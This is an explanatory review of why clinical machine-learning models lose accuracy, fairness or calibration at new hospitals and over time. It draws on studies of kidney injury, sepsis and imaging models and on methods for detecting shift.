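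The gap remained among veterans. According to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, it worsened, but the change was only about 0.01, and the test data for female veterans contained just 88 six-hour periods that preceded severe injury. The safer conclusion is that the update did not help them.

Cao then tested whether differences between the patients explained the problem. Cao used repeated sampling to assemble a group of Michigan women who matched the female veterans in average age and in the proportions who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The updated model worked about as well for this group as for other Michigan women. Cao therefore thinks that the veterans' hospitals probably care for women differently, which would make part of the problem concept shift. That is plausible but far from settled, because the two groups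 could still differ in ways that these four averages don't measure.

More veterans' records would help only with the shortage of examples, and slowly. Cao's cohort would need to be about 23 times larger, or some 6.4 million patients, to include as many women with severe injury as it had men with severe injury. Far fewer Michigan records were enough to improve the model there.

Later studies suggest that an imbalance between the sexes in the training data does not always harm a model's performance. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024) trained intensive care models on one sex, tested them on the other, and found no problem after correcting for how common kidney injury was in each group. But in liver cancer, *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* (2023) reported that the AUROC of a model trained on men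 fell from 0.927 in men to 0.834 in women, and that training on both sexes worked better than training on either alone. The two results may differ because of whether the same risk factors operate in both sexes. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern between hospitals in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*. They tested a model across six US health systems and traced its drop in performance to risk factors that differed between populations.

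The veterans' model is still a standard warning in the field, and *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a 2026 review, cites its weaker results in women. Newer models look better. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.84 in both sexes and takes this as a sign that the model does not systematically overestimate women's risk. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it cannot show whether the model overestimates their risk. At Michigan, Cao's original model ranked women and men equally well for any kidney injury and still overestimated risk more for women than for men.

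### The same code with a different meaning

Some of the difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the NIH came from the labels. Mount Sinai's X-rays counted as positive whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sites applied stricter rules. The "pneumonia" label therefore covered more patients at Mount Sinai than it would have under the stricter rules, and the dataset's column heading would not show this.

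Inputs have the same problem. In Cao's study, a veteran counted as having heart failure if the diagnosis appeared in the year before admission, but a Michigan patient counted if it appeared during the current stay. The heart failure rates were 14% among the veterans and 26% at Michigan, and some of that difference may come from the definitions. Another input, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, was not available at Michigan, so Cao marked it as missing for every Michigan patient. Among the veterans, a missing value could suggest a healthier patient, because staff usually measure this pressure in the very sick, but at Michigan the value was missing however sick the patient was.

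Even an accurate code's predictive value can depend on local routine. One of the strongest predictors in DeepMind's model was a billing code for kidney cancer. Cao suggests that the code may have signalled an upcoming operation to remove the kidney, in which case how well it predicts depends on when a hospital enters it. A disease can also appear before it has a code. Butler and colleagues note that Covid-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so earlier cases are recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

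A more sensitive test can change the meaning of a category without changing anyone's health. Suppose a new scan detects small metastases that the old one missed. Doctors move the patients who have them from "early" to "advanced" cancer. These patients were the sickest of the early group and are now among the healthiest of the advanced group, so average survival rises in both groups although nobody lives any longer. A model trained before the change would overestimate the risk of death in both groups.

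Dementia shows how widespread such differences are. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), from a laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes a study covering more than 3,000 counties. The study used hospital claims to Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. Non-specific codes such as "unspecified dementia" appeared in over 75% of dementia hospitalisations in every state. Patients who first received a specific code, such as Alzheimer's disease, often received a vaguer one at later admissions. Coding differed most from the national pattern in counties with more rural residents, more people eligible for Medicaid (insurance for people on low incomes) and more Black or Hispanic patients with dementia.

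This is concept shift, since the same code goes with a different probability of disease. Extra records from a specialist hospital would only teach the model that hospital's coding more precisely. The laboratory's proposed remedy is the Signal Fidelity Index (SFI), which scores how trustworthy each patient's record is. It averages six components:

- how specific the diagnosis codes are
- whether diagnoses stay the same between visits
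- how scattered the coding is
- whether the patient was seen in a suitable setting, such as a specialist clinic
- whether the medication fits the diagnosis
- whether the disease progresses in a consistent way

The method then adjusts the model's prediction:

adjusted prediction = raw prediction × [1 + α × (SFI − SFI_ref) / SFI_ref]

Here SFI_ref is the average score in a reference population, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Developers choose α once for each disease using known outcomes, which they then don't need at each new hospital. With a reference score of 0.60 and α = 2.5, the best value MGH found for dementia, the formula cuts a raw prediction of 40% to 20% for a patient with an SFI of 0.48 and raises it to 60% for a patient with an SFI of 0.72. It would raise a raw prediction of 70% to 105% for the second patient, so the result needs a cap before anyone reads it as a probability.

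In tests on 3,550 synthetic datasets, the adjustment improved AUROC for all six conditions studied, including by 7.3% for dementia. The laboratory acknowledges that the adjustment still needs to be validated on real records. The formula lowers the predicted risk of anyone with a vague or inconsistent record, and the Medicare study suggests that coding is most unusual where more patients are rural, poor, Black or Hispanic. If these patients' records also score low, a hospital using the index to find undiagnosed dementia could overlook more of them, even if AUROC improved on average.

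### When the training set has too much disease

Developers of cancer detectors often train and test on collections with far more cancer than a clinic would see, because a realistic sample would contain too few cases to learn from. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, RARE25, that measured how such systems perform on a realistic mix of cases. The task was to find neoplasia (early cancer or growths that may become cancer) in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that doctors check regularly by endoscopy.

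Eleven teams trained systems on 3,095 images from two Dutch hospitals, 158 of which showed neoplasia. The organisers tested the systems on 26,408 hidden images, 12% of which showed neoplasia, and then resampled those images to give 100 normal images for every abnormal one. They set each system's threshold so that it caught 90% of the neoplasia.

The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, combined 40 neural networks. On the full test set, its system reached an AUROC of 0.920, and 32% of its alarms were correct. When negative cases outnumbered positive ones 100 to 1, only 3.5% of its alarms were correct, which is about 28 false alarms for each correct one. No team did better at that ratio.

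The organisers changed only the proportion of abnormal images, so this is prevalence shift alone. The 32% figure implies that the winning system flagged about 27% of normal images. Among 100 normal images and one abnormal image, it would therefore raise 27 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones on average. About 3% of alarms would be correct, which is close to the measured result.

Recalibration cannot solve this. The winning team adjusted its predictions for the expected ratio, which makes the probabilities more realistic but leaves the ranking of images unchanged. If a hospital requires a system to catch 90% of neoplasia, the ranking and the prevalence determine how many alarms are false. With 100 normal images for every image of neoplasia, the system could flag no more than 0.9% of normal images if half its alarms are to be correct. Training on more examples of neoplasia, especially subtle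 ones, might help it get closer, because in the images that Jaspers and colleagues show, every team found the advanced lesions and most missed the faintest. All the teams trained their systems to separate two labelled classes. Jaspers and colleagues suggest instead learning what normal tissue looks like and flagging departures from it, because normal images are plentiful.

The training and test images differed in more than prevalence. A team from the University of Tokyo averaged an AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images but scored 0.771 on a separate development set, a drop that prevalence alone would not cause. Removing patients' identities to protect privacy had also left compression marks on some training images, while the test images had none. Another team covered the corners of its images with artificial masks so that its networks could not use them as a shortcut.

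### Fairness that did not travel

Developers can often correct a model that misses more disease in one group than in another, but the correction may work only at the original hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. They measured fairness as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom a model missed. For an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over.

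Several methods closed such gaps in Boston with little loss of AUROC. Some gave more weight to groups on which the model performed poorly. Others used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict a patient's group from the main network's internal representation of the X-ray, while the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. The aim is to stop the model from using age, sex or race as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

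Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston tended to have a high one elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Among 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three. For fluid around the lungs and age it was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair in California. Only the Californian dataset recorded race, so the results for race depend on one external site.

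A model trained in California to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong mistakenly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women. The gap between groups at a new hospital depends on the gap at the old one and on how much the move raises each group's error rate, but a developer can measure only the old gap in advance.

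Disease rates and images both differed significantly between the datasets, so several kinds of shift were present at once. Butler and colleagues describe one that could produce this result, a change in an unrecorded cause u that affects both the inputs and the outcome:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u | x), summed over the values of u

Suppose u is poverty. If poverty is closely tied to race in one city and hardly at all in another, P(u | x) differs between the cities, and so does the risk for patients with the same X-ray and race. This happens even if poverty affects health the same way in both cities. Collecting more X-rays from Boston would make the estimate of Boston's gap more precise but provide no information about poverty in Hanoi.

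Developers can still improve a model's chances of being fair on new data. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, finding and characteristic, models whose internal representation held the least information about patients' demographics had smaller gaps between groups, on average, than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. Adversarial training gave the best average result of the methods tested, but it may be the wrong choice where a characteristic affects the disease itself, as sex does in breast cancer. In Boston, among models that looked for normal X-rays, those with smaller gaps in missed disease also tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. A hospital that uses the predicted probabilities could then overestimate risk for one group and underestimate it for another, even though the model misses disease at the same rate in both.

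## How much accuracy is lost at a new hospital?

Most clinical models lose some accuracy at a new hospital, but the loss varies widely. In a review of 86 algorithms that read medical images, about half lost at least 0.05 on an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, a quarter lost at least 0.10, and a fifth lost nothing. A score can also fall because the new hospital's patients are harder to rank by risk, even if the model works as well as before.

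### Reviews of diagnostic models

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviews 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021. Of the 86 algorithms in those studies, 70 (81%) scored lower in external validation than in internal validation. If switching to external data made no difference, only about half would have scored lower by chance, so a real loss must be common. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristics associated with a larger loss, so a hospital could not have used the characteristics they examined to predict how a particular algorithm would do.

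Yu and colleagues note that the external datasets were usually smaller than the internal ones, so chance may account for part of the largest falls. Researchers may also be less willing to publish a failed external test, which would make the published losses smaller than the true ones. A rise in score also needs checking, because the external cases may be easier. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes an external test on a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples.

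Another review of early work, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), reports an average fall in performance of 6% across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The algorithms in this early work are now more than five years old, but newer reviews show losses of a similar size and just as much variation. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on data from one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol lost an average of 0.05 AUROC when tested on data from another.

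In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026), models for lupus, an autoimmune disease, caught 92% of cases in studies with only internal validation and 90% in studies with external validation. The average loss looks small, but only 9 of the 29 studies had an external test, and their results varied widely. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of the next similar study will fall, ran from 32% to 99%, so a hospital that installed one of these models could find that it catches nearly every case or misses about two-thirds of them.

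The loss of accuracy may depend on the type of data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital, and a model combining several kinds of data whose accuracy fell only from 97.5% to about 96%. A voice model's AUROC dropped from 0.98 to 0.78. A model based on movement and handwriting did worst. When researchers tested it on a language missing from its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Unlike brain anatomy, speech and writing change with language, but the list is too short to establish a rule.

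### Deployed models compared with clinicians

Many of these algorithms never left the laboratory. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, looked at models that regulators had approved or that hospitals were already using. They started with 296,499 articles, used software to narrow these down to 510 studies of such models, and kept the 171 that gave enough information about patients and performance. The studies covered 209,772 patients. In each comparison, the model and the clinicians judged the same cases:

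| Where researchers tested the model | Model's accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the country or city of development | 82.9% | 77.3% | +5.6 points |
| In another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | −2.2 points |

The models' advantage over clinicians disappeared at new hospitals. The clinicians' accuracy was almost the same in both rows, so the cases there were probably not much harder, at least for people. Chen and colleagues' p-values also imply that a change this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

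The two rows come from different studies, with different diseases, models and clinicians, not from testing the same 171 models in both settings. Clinicians also averaged 77.8% across all the studies, higher than in either row, so either some studies belong to neither group or one of the figures is wrong. Because the first row can include another hospital in the same city, the comparison may miss losses between neighbouring hospitals.

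Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is a crude measure. If 5% of patients are ill, a model that classifies every patient as healthy is 95% accurate.

The 2.2-point gap in the second row was not statistically significant, but the models and clinicians may still have differed in accuracy. The p-value was 0.45, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 45% of the time if there were no real difference. Together, the gap and p-value imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way. At new hospitals, the models could have been anywhere from about 8 points less accurate than the clinicians to about 4 points more accurate.

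Chen and colleagues describe a "performance parity paradox", in which models lose their advantage over clinicians in under-represented groups but still perform about as well. They argue that such models could be valuable where specialists are scarce. In lower-middle-income countries, though, the models scored 76.7% and the clinicians 82.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but only about eight studies came from these countries, so even a large real difference could have gone undetected.

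This evidence includes few patients from poorer countries. Of the 164 studies with a known location, 62.2% took place in high-income countries, 32.9% in upper-middle-income countries and none in low-income countries. China accounted for 47 studies and the United States for 31. The results by race are less reliable than those by country, because Chen and colleagues inferred race from the patients' country of origin when a study did not report it. Their search also ended in January 2024, so it missed nearly three years of newer systems.

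### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model was much less accurate in an independent test than its developer had reported. The company released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the alerts were correct.

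Some of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the team considered imprecise. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria as well. Wong and colleagues, who later tested both versions of the model, add that the original used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on these orders can score well without giving any useful warning.

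The Michigan result was not a fluke. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. For the original sepsis model, the average AUROC was 0.65. Three of Epic's other tools came much closer to the company's figures, but the tools for predicting death within about a year and missed appointments fell short by 0.13 and 0.15:

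| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average in independent tests | Range across tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Death or unplanned move to intensive care | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
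| Death in hospital, intensive care patients | 0.90 | 0.89 | one test |

The averages are a poor guide to any single hospital. For every tool with more than one study, at least 93% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the tests rather than chance. The original sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, all using the same software.

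Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and Epic recommends tuning it on at least 35,000 of a hospital's own encounters. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and this time independent results were just as good. Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same patients. But all four systems had tuned the new version first, so the study did not measure how well it works without tuning.

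The test also left out some of the patients whom doctors most need to recognise quickly. The model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore those scores. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition of sepsis during that hour without a blood count, so the analysis excluded them.

Researchers at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, tested the second version without local tuning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 when they used one score per hospital stay, but 0.62 when they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours.

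The first method tends to overstate a model's accuracy. For a patient who develops sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so most had little time to set off a false alarm. There were 6 false alerts for each correct one when counted per stay and 24 when counted hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

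Local tuning might have helped. At Mass General Brigham, also in the Boston area, the tuned model scored 0.84 when researchers judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. But the two analyses differ in other ways, so tuning may explain only part of the gap.

As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues cite. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

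### Harder patients or a worse model?

The same model can have a different AUROC in different groups of patients. In the Mass General Brigham study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the tuned second version of the model silently during 198,494 hospital encounters. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

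About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Many of these patients must have been easy to recognise as low-risk, so the model could easily rank them below patients with sepsis, which raises the AUROC. Patients ill enough to be admitted look more alike, and 10% of them had sepsis. The AUROC also fell as the urgency assigned by staff on arrival rose, from 0.95 for "less urgent" patients to 0.74 for those who needed immediate care.

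The mix of patients at a hospital, known as its case mix, can have this effect even on a perfect model. Suppose a model sorts patients into three groups and gives each group its exact risk of sepsis, at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each:

| Predicted and true risk | Patients at hospital A | With sepsis at A | Patients at hospital B | With sepsis at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 100 | 1 |
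| 10% | 150 | 15 | 500 | 50 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 400 | 160 |

Hospital A has 43 patients with sepsis and 957 without, which makes 43 × 957 = 41,151 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The model ranks the patient with sepsis higher in 34,900.5 of these pairs, counting ties as half, so its AUROC is 0.85. At hospital B it does so in 123,289.5 of 166,479 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.74. The model's probabilities are exactly right at both hospitals, and no other model with the same information could rank the patients better. The AUROC is lower at hospital B only because the mix of patients is different (covariate shift), but someone who saw only the two AUROCs would conclude that the model had failed to transfer.

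The same calculation can help separate the two explanations. An analyst can work out the AUROC that a new hospital's patients would produce if all the predicted risks were correct, then compare it with the AUROC the model achieves there. If the model actually scored 0.74 at hospital B, case mix would explain the whole drop from 0.85. If it scored 0.65, the model would be ranking patients worse than case mix alone would explain. The calculation requires real probabilities, and Epic's sepsis scores are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

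Case mix probably explains some of the variation in the Epic results. In the nine-hospital network, the original model had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common (about 12% of cases), and 0.72 at the two where it was rarest (4% to 5%). For the second version, Wong and colleagues found lower AUROCs at Michigan and Oregon, which are referral centres for complex cases, than at Emory and MetroHealth. The median encounter lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and 30 hours at Oregon. Wong and colleagues also suspect that sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival.

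Two of the three independent tests of Epic's tool for predicting death within about a year included only people with cancer, and gave AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered people aged 65 or over in general and gave 0.82, which is still below Epic's figure of 0.89, so case mix is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

Changing the definition of the outcome can also change the score, even with the same model and patients. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same encounters and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The difference of 0.09 between the lowest and highest is close to the 0.10 loss that Yu and colleagues count as substantial. A hospital should therefore check that both tests used the same definition before it treats a lower external score as a failure.

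Lower accuracy matters to the hospital even when the cause is harder patients and not a flaw in the model. If the alarm will be used only on the wards, the relevant figure is the 0.75 for admitted patients, even though the model does well with people who went home.

### From a national survey to hospital records

Retraining or tuning a model on local records is another way to tell a poor fit from harder patients. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *CardioMeta*, trained a model on 18,742 adults from NHANES, a national health survey in the United States. It estimates whether a person already has diabetes, high blood pressure or cardiovascular disease. The researchers removed the measurements that define each disease, such as blood sugar for diabetes, so that the model could not simply read off the answer. They then applied it to 42,386 patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database:

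| Test | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Later survey participants | 0.839 | 0.132 |
| Hospital patients, unchanged model | 0.746 | 0.184 |
| Hospital patients, after tuning on hospital records | 0.812 | 0.151 |

Averaged over the three diseases, the unchanged model lost 0.093 in AUROC, and tuning recovered 0.066 of that, or about 70%. Harder patients can't explain the part that tuning recovered, because the patients came from the same hospital population. The other 0.027 could be due to case mix, the limited amount of tuning, or both.

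The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It also depends on how common the disease is, which makes scores from different populations hard to compare. Cardiovascular disease affected 11.6% of the later survey participants and 35.1% of the hospital patients, and the other two diseases were also more common in hospital. Predicting each disease's overall rate for everyone would give an average score of about 0.16 in the survey and 0.23 in the hospital. Much of the rise from 0.132 to 0.184 could therefore come from the higher disease rates. The improvement after tuning is more informative because the disease rates in hospital had not changed.

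This test was deliberately severe. The hospital patients were older than the survey participants, with a median age of 64 against 51, and had more than twice as much missing data. The labels were also defined differently, since the survey relied partly on what participants said about their health, while the hospital relied largely on diagnosis codes. Two hospitals would usually have more in common than a household survey and a hospital, but Pacmed Critical showed a similar pattern between two Dutch hospitals, where full retraining recovered all the lost accuracy.

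### Models that transferred well

Some models work nearly as well at new hospitals without local tuning. Epic's tool for predicting death in intensive care scored 0.89 on 63,775 patients at the Mayo Clinic, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.90. Its Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, averaged 0.79 in independent tests, compared with Epic's 0.80. This may be partly because hospitals agree on whether a patient has died but can disagree about who has sepsis. A clear outcome isn't enough to ensure that a model stays accurate, though, since the tool for predicting death within about a year fell well short of its developer's figure.

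Sepsis tools can also transfer. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.81 for the Sepsis ImmunoScore in external validation. The tool sorts patients into four risk groups. In the external test, none of the patients in the lowest group died in hospital, compared with 18.2% of those in the highest.

A model can perform well on average and still perform badly at individual sites. The Deterioration Index scored between 0.72 and 0.85 at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. In a separate test on 500 Covid-19 patients, it scored 0.63, about the same as the original sepsis model at Michigan.

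## Does a model stay reliable after it is installed, and how is change detected?

Hospitals often test a model once, before installing it, and then use it for years while staff, software and laboratory methods change. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after installation. System A estimated the risk that a ward patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours, and system B estimated the risk of sepsis. System C helped outpatient specialists diagnose patients from laboratory results, and system D used measurements from CT and MRI scans to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days.

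Nobody retrained the models or changed their alarm thresholds during the study, but all four became less accurate. These are the figures for system A, which made 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients:

| Period | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before installation | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| First six months of use | 0.81 | 0.88 | −0.18 |
| After six months | 0.78 | 0.71 | −0.36 |

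In the first six months, the AUROC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, fell by no more than chance could explain, but the calibration slope had already moved clearly away from its ideal value of 1. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have seen little wrong during that time. If Kopanitsa fitted the slope and intercept together, a predicted risk of 80% in the last period corresponded to an actual risk of about 65%, and a predicted risk of 5% to about 8%.

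System B changed in the same way, and system C changed least. System D's AUROC, however, fell from 0.86 to 0.83 in the first six months, while its calibration slope was still close to 1. The AUROC then fell to 0.79, and the slope ended at 0.89. Calibration was therefore the better early warning for some systems but not all.

Kopanitsa then looked for changes that went along with the worsening calibration. In this table, a more negative number means a closer link with a falling slope:

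| What changed | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inputs missing | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data arriving later | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Patients' demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Chance could explain all four demographic figures and the late-data figure for system C. In systems A and B, the inputs that went missing most were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and parts of the record that staff had not yet filled in. The patients may have been much the same as before, but the model had less information about them.

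These are associations from one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what else changed there. Each system has at most about 24 monthly data points, and two measures that both change steadily over two years will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Kopanitsa's combined analysis adjusts for time, and missing data tended to increase before or alongside the loss of calibration. That makes a causal link more plausible, but a new record system could have both delayed the data and changed how staff treated patients. The study also excluded systems that developers had retrained or adjusted, so its findings describe systems left unchanged.

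### Two German hospitals where the AUROC held steady

An earlier study, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), seems to contradict this. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models to predict acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at a community hospital and at a specialist heart and diabetes centre. They tested each model on data from later years, up to 2021, and found no significant difference in AUROC between any two years.

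The alarm rate did change at the community hospital. The share of stays with a sepsis alarm rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the model's AUROC was similar (0.963 and 0.956) and about 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. For the same number of stays, staff would have received alarms for about 45% more of them. The increase began before the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link it to the growing number of observations in patient records, though records also grew at the heart centre, where alarm rates stayed level.

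Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre, but not for kidney injury at either site. This may be because the researchers identified kidney injury by applying a fixed rule to laboratory values, but relied on discharge codes for the other two conditions, and those codes depend on coding habits.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models remained as useful as before, because their net benefit did not change significantly. Net benefit weighs correct alarms against false ones:

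net benefit = (correct alarms / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the risk at which the model raises an alarm. For sepsis at the community hospital, t was 2.67%, so in the formula about 36 false alarms cancel out one correct alarm. The extra 53 alarms per 1,000 stays, almost all false, therefore count about as much as missing one and a half cases of sepsis. That is a small loss by this measure, but the measure does not account for nurses who start to ignore alarms.

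The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement between the two studies, because in both, calibration could shift while the AUROC barely changed. It does not explain why the AUROCs in Kopanitsa's study eventually fell by 0.02 to 0.07 and those in the German study did not.

The timing of the predictions may explain more. The German study scored each patient at the end of the stay, when even the slowest laboratory result had arrived, so delays in the data could have little effect. Kopanitsa scored every prediction using the data available at the time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the apparent performance of Epic's sepsis model also depended on how researchers analysed the data. The German study was also a simulation on past records, so its models did not depend on live data feeds. Scoring one installed system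 over several years, both at the end of each stay and at the time of each prediction, would show how much the timing matters.

### Detecting a shift before the outcomes are known

Calculating an AUROC or a calibration slope requires outcomes, which may not be available for weeks. Label-free shift detection looks instead for changes in the data going into a model or in the predictions coming out. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried several methods on artificially altered records and chose one that works like this:

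1. Take a reference group of past patients and a group of recent ones. For continuous monitoring, the recent group came from a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.
2. Run both groups through a classifier that has learned from past patients to predict the outcome, here death in hospital within two weeks. This reduces 91 inputs, recorded over several days, to a predicted risk for each patient.
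3. Measure how far apart the two sets of predictions are, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
4. Calculate a p-value for that distance, on the assumption that both groups came from the same population.
5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, such as 0.05 or 0.01.

MMD uses a similarity score k, which is 1 for two identical predictions and approaches 0 as they move apart:

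MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are predictions for two past patients, and b and b′ are predictions for two recent ones. Suppose the average similarity is 0.90 among past patients, 0.88 among recent patients and 0.80 between the groups. Then MMD² is 0.90 + 0.88 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.18. If the groups were alike, predictions would be as similar between groups as within them, and MMD² would be close to zero. MMD can also detect when predictions have become more spread out around the same average, which a comparison of averages would miss.

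A common way to get the p-value is to mix the two groups, divide them at random many times and recalculate MMD each time. If 4 of 1,000 random divisions give an MMD at least as large as the original value, the p-value is about 0.004.

A hospital that tests every day at the 0.01 level should expect about four false alarms a year even if nothing changes. These will tend to fall on consecutive days, because each 14-day window shares 13 days with the next. With enough patients, the test will also detect differences too small to matter, since a p-value does not measure the size of a shift.

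A more serious limitation is that the method cannot detect concept shift when patients' measurements stay the same. When specialists redefined sepsis in 2016, the measurements did not change, so a model would have kept making the same predictions and the detector would not have raised an alert. Detecting this kind of shift requires comparing predictions with outcomes.

Kopanitsa's results suggest that hospitals could run a simpler check alongside this one by tracking how many inputs are missing and how late they arrive. Many hospital systems already record this information. This check also makes it clearer what to repair, since a technician can investigate a delayed laboratory feed but has no obvious response to a high MMD.

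### What the method found in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues applied the method to 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Five were academic hospitals, which combine care with teaching and research, and two were community hospitals. The researchers compared patients who differed in one respect at a time:

| Difference between the groups | Shift detected? |
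|---|---|
| Men and women | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and larger for younger patients |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute hospital | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Change in the number of D-dimer or BNP tests at one hospital | Yes |
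| Covid-19 period as a whole | No |
| April 2020, the first Covid-19 wave | Yes |

(D-dimer is a blood marker of clotting, and BNP is a marker of strain on the heart.)

The first wave of Covid-19 changed the patient population for a few weeks, and averaging over the whole period hid the change. A shorter time window catches brief changes like this but contains fewer patients, which makes small shifts harder to detect.

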